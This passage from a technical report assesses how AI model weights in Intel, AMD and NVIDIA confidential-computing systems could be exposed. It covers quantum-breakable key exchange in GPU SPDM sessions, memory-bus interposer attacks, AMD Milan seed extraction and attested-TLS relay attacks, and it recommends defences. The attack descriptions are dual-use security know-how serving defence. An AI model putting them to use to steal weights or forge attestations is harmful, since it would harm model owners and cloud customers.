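D'Onghia and Lioy propose hash-based signatures for firmware and a fast algorithm for attestation. They cite earlier tests in which FALCON, the scheme behind FN-DSA, signed and verified more efficiently than ECDSA and an early form of ML-DSA. FN-DSA's signatures are much smaller than ML-DSA's, but it relies on floating-point arithmetic that many small security processors lack. D'Onghia and Lioy also want attestation systems to support several algorithms, so that operators can switch if one fails.

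A chip maker could also sign each report with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. A verifier that required both signatures would be safe as long as either scheme remained unbroken, and keeping the P-384 signature would add only 96 bytes. Bernstein's forecast that software bugs will produce millions of breakable ML-DSA keys is a good reason to use both.

### Post-quantum TPMs

TPM attestation now has a post-quantum standard. On 22 March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM specifications, announced version 185 of TPM 2.0 in *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). The new version adds ML-DSA for attestation keys, to counter forged attestations. It also adds ML-KEM for endorsement keys, which identify a TPM and let others send it secrets, to protect those secrets from being recorded now and decrypted later.

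A cloud provider could add ML-DSA to its virtual TPMs without waiting for Intel or AMD, but the owner of the weights would then have to trust the provider instead of the chip maker.

The two kinds of evidence can still be useful together. A key service could require both a P-384 report from the processor and an ML-DSA quote from the provider's virtual TPM, each containing the hash of the same enclave public key. An outside attacker with a quantum computer could then forge the report but not the quote. The provider could produce a false quote, but would need a quantum computer or another way to attack the hardware to produce a false report. The certificates for the virtual TPM's key would also need post-quantum signatures. An owner could adopt this before the chip makers are ready, but only if the provider offers it.

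### What the dates mean for a model owner

The US government's 2031 deadline for post-quantum signatures covers only federal agencies' most important systems, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that NIST plans to disallow RSA and ECDSA after 2035. Intel's 2030 goal is earlier than both dates, but a server bought in 2029 and used for six years would run until 2035.

The company in the earlier example, which releases a model in 2027, can refuse classical attestations from January 2030 only if enough rented machines can produce post-quantum ones by then. If Intel's first post-quantum quotes arrive with platforms launched during 2030, refusing classical quotes that January would leave the company with no Intel machines to use. It would probably have to keep accepting classical quotes for another year or two while cloud providers installed new servers.

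If a capable quantum computer existed from January 2029, a delay until January 2031 would raise the company's exposure to forgery from one year to two. A delay until January 2032 would raise it to three, the same as if the company had never planned to switch. Account credentials can still stop an outsider who has forged an attestation. Ordinary AWS credentials sign requests with a symmetric key, which Shor's algorithm can't break. But credentials offer little protection against a malicious host that handles them.

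## How do the processor and the Nvidia GPU agree the keys that protect weights between them?

Hybrid TLS and X-Wing can protect the data key on its way into the enclave, but they don't protect the weights as they move from the processor to the GPU. The keys for that transfer come from SPDM, which in NVIDIA's driver uses an elliptic curve that a quantum computer could break.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but not of the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, the software that lets programs use the GPU. To find out how the system works, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025) modified the driver to log its exchanges with an H100, intercepted its encryption calls, and filled the gaps from NVIDIA's patents and talks.

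### How the GPU starts

An attacker who controls the host can try to replace the GPU's firmware, so the GPU has to check it every time it starts. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a microcontroller on the GPU that starts from code in read-only memory, begins the checks. The driver sends the FSP the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists a SHA-384 hash and an RSA key and signature of about 3,000 bits. The FSP starts the firmware only if the signature is valid.

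In confidential mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region that the host can't reach over PCIe. A firewall also hides most of the registers that control the GPU. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole register window from outside, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. They could not identify the purpose of the 1,042 fields that still returned values, because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

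The enclave can't write directly to the protected region either. It has to pass data through memory that the host can see, so it needs to share keys with the GPU.

### One key exchange, 44 keys

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a standard from the industry body DMTF. Its handshake resembles that of TLS 1.3, with the driver in the client's role and the GSP in the server's:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, and the driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
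2. The driver sends a temporary public key.
3. The GPU returns its own temporary public key, a signature over the messages so far, and a message authentication code.
4. The driver checks both, computes the shared secret, and returns an authentication code of its own.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a driver source file copyrighted 2022–2024, sets the algorithms. The key exchange is elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman on P-384, and the GPU signs with ECDSA on the same curve. The hash is SHA-384, and the cipher is AES-256-GCM, which also detects tampering. A comment in the code describes this as the only supported configuration.

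Newer drivers may differ, but some evidence suggests that elliptic curves are still in use. According to a Red Hat feature request, the driver failed to open its SPDM session on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6, and an NVIDIA engineer confirmed that the driver needs the kernel's elliptic-curve modules for both key exchange and signatures. In December 2025, NVIDIA also listed P-384 for attesting its network devices.

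The driver takes one master secret from the session and derives every other key from it. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands, small memory transfers, error reports | 6 |
| SEC2, a security processor | Commands that start work or erase memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for user programs and the kernel | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |

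The separate keys limit the damage if one leaks, but anyone who recovers the master secret can derive all 44.

A session can last as long as the enclave runs. The driver sets it up when it loads, and NVIDIA recommends in its operations guide keeping the driver's state alive while the GPU is idle. Otherwise the driver destroys the shared secret, and the GPU won't accept a new session until a reset has erased its memory.

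### How the weights cross the bus

Once the keys exist, the enclave re-encrypts the weights with AES-256-GCM, using a copy engine's key for the host-to-GPU direction. It passes the ciphertext to the GPU through the staging buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also read. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the ciphertext and decrypts it into the protected region.

Each encryption also uses a new counter value, so the host can't pass off an old block as a new one.

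Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this because the CUDA driver that handles these copies is closed-source. They replaced the encryption library that the driver calls and watched the driver fetch the copy engines' keys. So eight of the 44 keys, one for each copy engine, probably protect the weights on their way into an H100.

### How the GPU proves that it is genuine

The GPU's signature in the SPDM handshake is useful only if the signing key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's driver doesn't check this during the handshake, because the function that the SPDM library calls to check the GPU's certificates always reports success. According to a comment in the code, a separate verifier is responsible for the check. Until that verifier has run, the other end of the session could be an impostor program on the host.

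The verifier usually runs inside the enclave. It relies on the GPU's fused identity key, which NVIDIA certifies through a chain that ends at its own root. At each start, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier then works:

1. It swaps the root certificate it received for its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
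2. It checks the chain of five certificates and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has been revoked.
3. It requests a report, signed with the attestation key, that contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration.
4. It compares those with the values that NVIDIA publishes, under its own signature, for that driver and firmware version.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready. The driver accepts no work before then, but NVIDIA (2025) notes that users can set the ready flag by hand and that a GPU in developer mode starts with it set. A program that handles secret weights should therefore wait for the verifier's result and ignore the flag.

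The owner's key service can rely on this check without examining the GPU's evidence itself, because the processor's attestation covers the software in the enclave, including the verifier. An approved program won't send weights to a GPU that fails. A stricter key service, as in NVIDIA's reference design, examines the evidence before it releases the data key. NVIDIA's verification service can condense the evidence into a signed token. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the token's fields, which include the nonce, the GPU's model, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

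The enclave should send this evidence through a TLS connection that starts inside the enclave, or put a hash of it in the processor's report data. Otherwise, the host could substitute evidence from a genuine GPU in another machine.

An attacker with a quantum computer could defeat both arrangements. They could compute a GPU's private identity key from its certificate, certify an attestation key of their own, and run a program on the host that poses as the GPU. The genuine enclave would accept the false report and encrypt the weights for the impostor. The attacker would not need to forge anything from Intel or AMD, so post-quantum signatures on processor attestations alone wouldn't prevent the theft. Forging the RSA signature on the GPU's firmware would be less direct, because altered firmware would still change the measurements in the report.

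### What someone could record today

An attacker can already record the SPDM handshake and the encrypted weights that follow it on the link between the processor and the GPU. If they recorded both and later used Shor's algorithm to recover the shared secret, they could derive the same 44 keys as the driver. They could also predict the counter values and use the tamper check in AES-GCM to confirm when a key and counter were right.

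Anyone who controls the hypervisor could make the recording with software alone, because the driver places its SPDM messages in unprotected memory and the host can read the staging buffer. An attacker without control of the host would need a probe on the bus. In its release notes for a mode that lacks key rotation, NVIDIA warns that an attacker with physical access or superuser rights could capture the ciphertext and try to break it or the key.

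| | Tapping the network | Recording on the GPU's host |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | Anywhere along the route | In control of the machine, or next to it |
| What they have to collect | One key release, and the encrypted weights from any copy at any time | The SPDM handshake and the weights from the same session |
| Key exchanges to break | One for the whole model, if its weights share a data key | One for each GPU |
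| What the owner can do | Use hybrid TLS and post-quantum key wrapping | Choose who runs the host; the driver fixes the algorithms |

The 400 gigabytes of weights in NVIDIA's test model would need at least five 80-gigabyte H100s, so an attacker would have to run Shor's algorithm at least five times. A recording that starts after the driver has loaded is useless because it lacks the public keys. But whoever controls the host can shut down the enclave and record the next start, when the enclave loads the weights again.

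If the company that releases its model in January 2027 uses hybrid TLS and X-Wing, an eavesdropper on the internet gets nothing from a recording. But a malicious host operator who records the link to the GPU that month, and gains access to a quantum computer in January 2029, still gets the weights three years before they lose their value. Far fewer people could do this, but they are the people the company bought confidential computing to guard against.

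If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, this link is in a better position than many TLS connections, because it uses P-384.

NVIDIA's key rotation feature limits how much data a single AES key encrypts. It is unlikely to protect against someone who has broken the SPDM exchange, because they can also derive the new keys if those come from the same master secret. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not yet support rotation on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode.

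An owner could try adding another layer of encryption. A program on the GPU would create an ML-KEM key pair in protected memory, and the enclave would encrypt the weights to that key before the normal copy. The program would need a source of randomness on the GPU, because a random seed sent by the processor would cross the same bus, and an attacker who decrypted a recording of the bus traffic would also have the seed. Decrypting the weights a second time would also slow down loading.

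### What SPDM 1.4 adds

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) already lists post-quantum algorithms in all their standard sizes: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The order of the handshake stays the same. The driver would send a temporary ML-KEM public key, and the GPU would run Encaps on it and return the ciphertext with its signature.

SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode. The two sides choose one algorithm for each purpose, so they can't combine P-384 with ML-KEM. TLS avoids the same restriction by giving the pair of algorithms a single group number, and a later version of SPDM could do the same. Until then, a GPU maker that adopts ML-KEM has to drop the elliptic curve. Bernstein's worry about software bugs applies here, because owners can't inspect the ML-KEM code in NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware. Even so, ML-KEM alone, unlike P-384, would protect recorded traffic against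 Shor's algorithm.

SPDM negotiates key exchange and signatures separately, so a GPU could adopt ML-KEM and keep signing with P-384 for a while. That would be enough to keep recorded traffic from being decrypted later. GPUs already in use might be able to make this change, because the GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it at each start. NVIDIA could update both ends of the exchange in one release, if the GSP can run ML-KEM acceptably. NVIDIA has not said it plans to do so.

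Replacing the signatures is harder, because the identity key is in the GPU's fuses and NVIDIA certified it at manufacture. SPDM 1.4 makes the transition easier for new devices by allowing a separate "bank" of up to eight certificate chains for each signature algorithm, so a new GPU could offer both P-384 and ML-DSA. A verifier would have to require ML-DSA, however, or an attacker could forge the P-384 chain.

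### What post-quantum SPDM costs

Intel engineers built a post-quantum version of SPDM three years before the standard added post-quantum algorithms. In *Post Quantum Design in SPDM for Device Authentication and Key Establishment* (2022), they tested it between a programmable network card and its host, both with Intel Core processors, using early forms of ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, as well as FALCON. Unlike SPDM 1.4, their design included a hybrid mode, which combined the classical and post-quantum shared secrets much as TLS does. One combination used P-384 with Kyber-768 for key exchange, and ECDSA with the draft of ML-DSA for signatures.

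On the host, hybrid cryptography took less than twice as long as classical cryptography. On the device, signing took most of the time. The draft version of ML-DSA performed much better than FALCON, the opposite of the result in the tests that D'Onghia and Lioy cite. Signing and verifying both took far longer with the draft version of SLH-DSA.

These results probably understate the signing time on a GPU, perhaps noticeably, because the microcontroller that answers SPDM requests there is much slower than a Core processor. But the handshake happens only once each time the driver loads, and even a one-second delay would be small compared with the time it takes to load hundreds of gigabytes.

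The messages would also grow. With the largest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two key shares and the GPU's signature take up

1,568 + 1,568 + 4,627 = 7,763 bytes

compared with 3 × 96 = 288 bytes for P-384. SPDM has been able to split large messages into chunks since version 1.2, so this shouldn't require another change to the protocol.

### Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware

The staging buffer slows transfers down because software in the enclave has to encrypt every block. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are designed to remove the buffer by letting the GPU read and write the enclave's private memory directly. Both use the TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) standard, which governs how an enclave accepts and later releases a device, and the IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) standard, which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

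TDISP and IDE both depend on SPDM. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the host starts an SPDM exchange with the GPU. The TEE Security Manager, a trusted component on the processor's side, checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the enclave, which decides whether to accept the GPU. An SPDM session also protects IDE's keys in transit. After the enclave accepts the GPU, a marker bit on each PCIe packet identifies trusted traffic, and the processor's memory-mapping hardware restricts which private memory the GPU can reach.

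An attacker who recorded the link's traffic and later broke the SPDM exchange could read the IDE keys and use them to decrypt the weights. Recording the traffic should be harder than it is with a staging buffer, though, because host software has no copy of the bulk ciphertext to save, so the attacker would need physical access to the bus.

Today, NVIDIA writes the software at both ends of the SPDM session. With TDX Connect or SEV-TIO, the component at the processor's end belongs to Intel's or AMD's platform, so the processor maker and the GPU maker both have to support ML-KEM before a session can use it. Gu and colleagues expected the new design to arrive with Blackwell, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's confidential mode for Blackwell still used the staging buffer.

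### Links between GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode lets eight GPUs share one enclave. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs, so someone who tapped NVLink could read the data without a quantum computer.

NVIDIA introduced NVLink encryption with Blackwell. Gu and colleagues expected it to need a separate key for each pair of GPUs (28 pairs among eight GPUs), since one GPU can't read another's protected memory. The sender would encrypt data and write it to a small unprotected area of memory, and the receiver would copy it from there and decrypt it.

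NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera processors. NVIDIA (2026) calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus and NVLink connection. If each pair of GPUs still had its own key, the rack would need 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 keys. If the GPUs agreed on those keys with elliptic curves, a recording of NVLink would carry the same risk as a recording of PCIe, though the attacker would have to tap connections inside the rack.

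Vera Rubin also changes the link between processor and GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), the chips communicate over a version of NVLink at 1.8 terabytes per second, about seven times the speed of the latest PCIe. The article also says NVIDIA planned to ship the system in the second half of 2026. Because NVIDIA makes both chips, it could move this link to ML-KEM without waiting for Intel or AMD.

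NVIDIA does not appear to have said publicly whether it will use post-quantum algorithms for SPDM, GPU attestation or NVLink. Its post-quantum product, cuPQC, is a set of libraries for running cryptography on its GPUs. Developers can use it to speed up TLS handshakes or sign code, but it doesn't change how the GPU sets up its own keys. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise for a particular GPU and driver, an owner should assume that the link uses P-384. If the weights have to stay secret into the 2030s, the owner's main protection on this link is to run them only on machines whose operator the owner trusts not to record the traffic.

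## Which attacks on enclaves need no quantum computer?

An operator who can open the server running a model may not need to record encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used cheap hardware to extract secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys with software alone, and showed that some services accept an attestation relayed from another machine. None of these attacks depends on breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, so post-quantum algorithms would not have stopped them.

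### Reading the memory bus

On servers, Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone monitoring the memory bus can see when a value repeats and can work out what it is if only a few values are possible. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's earlier enclaves on PC processors avoided this weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up the stronger protection to reach a terabyte, and large models need that kind of capacity.

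Three attacks from autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Systems affected | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Brief access to the motherboard; a module costing under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
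| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Access to the server; parts costing under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Access to the server; parts costing under $1,000; control of the host's operating system | The key that certifies a machine's TDX attestations; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

Battering RAM could expose weights directly, because it lets an attacker read protected memory through addresses they control. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack. According to KU Leuven's announcement, it leaves no trace, and possible routes to the motherboard include data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance.

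WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory bus. They work well for extracting cryptographic keys but would be a poor way to read hundreds of gigabytes of weights, which vary too much for ciphertext matching. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date, then used it to sign TDX quotes for software running with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own.

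A key service that checked both the measurements and the GPU would find the measurements approved and the GPU real, and send the data key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it. Unlike a forger with a quantum computer, the attacker needs one genuine machine, which they can buy.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain whose validators all hold the same master key, and used it to get that master key. A data key sent to every enclave running a model has the same weakness, because an attacker needs to break only one of those enclaves.

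Hybrid key exchange does not protect against an attacker at one end of the connection. Post-quantum attestation signatures would not have helped either, because the attacker copies the signing key instead of computing it from the public key. The researchers attacked elliptic-curve code. ML-DSA code might leak more or less, but it would rely on the same memory encryption.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of what their enclaves protect against. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for Battering RAM or WireTap, and it kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD announced that it would not release mitigations, and it said so again after the TEE.fail attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

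The scope of the promise is probably not the only reason for the lack of fixes. AMD released fixes for a different physical attack in late 2025, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that one out of scope too. Firmware could fix that attack, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. Newer Xeons have an integrity mode that Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, but it can't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

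An owner's best defence is therefore to control which machines may receive the key. Intel notes that operators can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor can be attacked by anyone with a server, an interposer and whatever credentials the service requires. If it accepts only listed machines at a provider the owner trusts, an attacker has to gain access to one of them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a general form of this check, in which the attestation also proves which organisation the machine belongs to.

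### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

Attackers don't always need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of the VCEK, the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, from third-generation EPYC (Milan) processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. AMD's threat model assumes a malicious operator has both.

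The chip derives the VCEK for each firmware version by hashing a secret seed repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. The hashes can't be reversed, so old firmware can't compute the VCEK for a newer version. Shen and Qin got around this by using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor, then reaching the seed through poorly protected fuses. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, so even a report that lists the latest firmware may be false.

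AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that an internal expert saw no need for action on the second step because it depends on the first. That reply doesn't address the main finding, because an operator can reinstall the old firmware, and the VCEK is meant to make that harmless.

The attack exposes weights indirectly, by using a forged attestation to obtain the data key. Adding post-quantum signatures in a firmware update would not repair these chips. If AMD derived an ML-DSA key from the same seed, anyone with the seed could compute that key too. A key service can refuse Milan processors, since AMD issues its certificates by processor family.

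Refusing individual chips may not protect owners who accept the VLEK, the key that AMD issues to cloud providers. Shen and Qin write that the VLEK reaches each chip through a channel secured by the VCEK. An attacker who took the seed from a provider's Milan server might therefore also recover the VLEK, whose certificate does not identify a chip.

### Flaws that makers can patch

Some software flaws let an attacker break the enclave itself without a false attestation. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review with Intel that found one flaw that let a malicious host fully compromise a TDX virtual machine, and four that leaked memory from the TDX module. Such a host could read the data key and any weights in the processor's memory, whatever algorithms had protected them in transit. Intel has fixed all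 five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

The fix takes longer to affect key release. Intel published the verification data for these flaws on 10 February 2026, but its service does not provide that data by default until 10 February 2027, according to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Until then, a key service that uses the default can still rate an unpatched machine as up to date. The owner can request the early data with a single setting, but the key service will then refuse machines that the cloud provider hasn't updated.

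AMD has had similar problems. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw on some Zen 5 processors that could let a host administrator compromise a guest's integrity. According to AMD, an earlier flaw in the code that checks microcode signatures could let an administrator load malicious microcode. Because the error was in the check, a post-quantum signature algorithm with an equally flawed check would have been no safer.

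### Relaying a genuine attestation

An attacker can also relay a real enclave's attestation without attacking the hardware. This attack targets attested TLS, in which the enclave acts as a TLS server and proves during the connection what software it runs. A client, such as a model owner delivering a data key, connects to the attacker by mistake. The attacker opens a second connection to the real enclave and passes its attestation to the client. The client then sends its secret over its connection to the attacker, who can read it.

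To prevent this, the enclave has to put something into the report data that ties the attestation to one TLS session. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail*, examined seven choices for this value with ProVerif, an automatic checker for security protocols, and found attacks on all of them. The common problem is that the enclave sends its attestation in the middle of the handshake, so it can't tie the attestation to the keys that will encrypt the client's data. Those keys don't exist yet, because they depend on the handshake messages up to the server's Finished message, which comes later.

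The systems examined fail under different conditions. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' private messages, uses only a random number from the client, so the attacker can forward that number to a real enclave. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems for running software in enclaves, and the platform Cocos AI also include the server's public key. An attacker then needs the matching private key, which could leak through a software flaw, through a memory attack, or because another program supplied it to the enclave. The TEE.fail memory attack took signing keys from OpenSSL in AMD virtual machines, and many TLS servers use OpenSSL.

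CVE-2026-33697 covers only Cocos AI (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-33697*, 2026). *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also describes Meta's design as vulnerable and lists a separate advisory that Edgeless Systems published in July. Cocos AI acknowledges the limitation in *TLS and TEEs*. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system, but without formal methods, as Sardar (2026) pointed out.

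A relay gives the attacker whatever the client sends. For Meta, that would be users' requests, not model weights. If an owner sends a data key over attested TLS, the attacker would get the key and could use it to decrypt a copy of the weights. The attacker doesn't forge anything, so post-quantum signatures on the attestation would all verify. Hybrid key exchange would also work as intended, but the client would share one key with the attacker, and the attacker would share another with the enclave. Sardar and colleagues state that their result holds even if the key exchange is perfectly strong.

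They recommend attesting after the handshake, so that the enclave can put a hash of the TLS exporter value in the report data. TLS 1.3's "early exporter" does not work for this purpose because, in an ordinary handshake, it depends only on the client's first message, so the attacker can compute it too. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, another approach for software that is hard to change. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary key share came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

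Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of CVE-2026-33697, 7.5 out of 10, with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware flaws, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weaker than it looks because TEE.fail and WireTap have no score. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the failure was in one way of tying attestation to a connection, not in the underlying hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the distinction is sound. Wrapping a data key under a public key in the report data also fails if the private key leaks. However, the enclave uses the private key once and erases it, while a TLS server's key may stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

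### Can the post-quantum migration of enclaves wait?

One possible conclusion is that owners and chip makers should deal with these flaws first, since attackers can use them now and a capable quantum computer may be years away. The researchers who found the flaws don't appear to have argued this, though their results are the best evidence for it. The opposing case comes mostly from government guidance on key exchange in general. Moody and colleagues at NIST put key exchange ahead of signatures because nobody can protect traffic after it has been recorded, and the US executive order also sets an earlier deadline for key exchange than for signatures.

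For key wrapping, the answer depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | Could get the weights now | Would gain from a recording | Effect of post-quantum key wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | Only with a forged or relayed attestation | Yes | Stops later decryption of the data key |
| Host administrator who can't touch the hardware | On unpatched machines and Milan processors | Yes | Protects the data key, but not the link to the GPU |
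| Someone with access to the motherboard | Probably | Rarely needs one | Almost none |

An attacker has a strong reason to wait for a quantum computer only in the last row. A network eavesdropper who can't get a false attestation past the key service has no use for an interposer, and recording traffic to decrypt later is the cheapest attack left.

The argument from irreversibility also applies to present attacks, since nobody can take back weights stolen through a forged attestation in 2027. An owner with time for only one change this week should restrict which machines may receive the key, because that blocks an attack that costs perhaps a thousand dollars plus a server. But the flaws found so far are no good reason to delay post-quantum wrapping. Restricting the machines is a policy change that doesn't take months, wrapping adds only a few kilobytes to each key release, and an owner who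 has to rewrite an attested TLS connection to stop relays is already changing the code that would do the wrapping.

Waiting to adopt post-quantum algorithms is easier to justify for attestation signatures. A forger without a quantum computer can't exploit the future weakness of today's P-256 or P-384 signatures, and replacing them would not have prevented any of the forgeries described here. Owners depend on chip makers to make the change. Even then, a post-quantum key gives little protection if an operator can copy it from memory or compute it from a leaked seed, so protecting the key matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

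Chip makers should work on post-quantum signatures alongside the hardware repairs. Stronger memory encryption and better-protected fuses both require new chips, and a generation that ships with those repairs but classical signatures could still be running when forgery becomes possible. The measures that work against stolen keys would then fail. A list of approved machines shuts out an attacker who opened up their own server, but a quantum attacker could compute the key of a machine on the list from its certificate.

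If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, replacing P-256 in TDX quotes would be as urgent as any hardware repair, and Intel would find it much harder to justify waiting.

The link between processor and GPU falls between the two cases. An operator with physical access may be able to take the data key in 2027, so has little reason to record SPDM traffic to decrypt later. An administrator who controls a patched host only through software can still record that traffic, so NVIDIA has a reason to move SPDM to ML-KEM before Intel and AMD repair their memory encryption.
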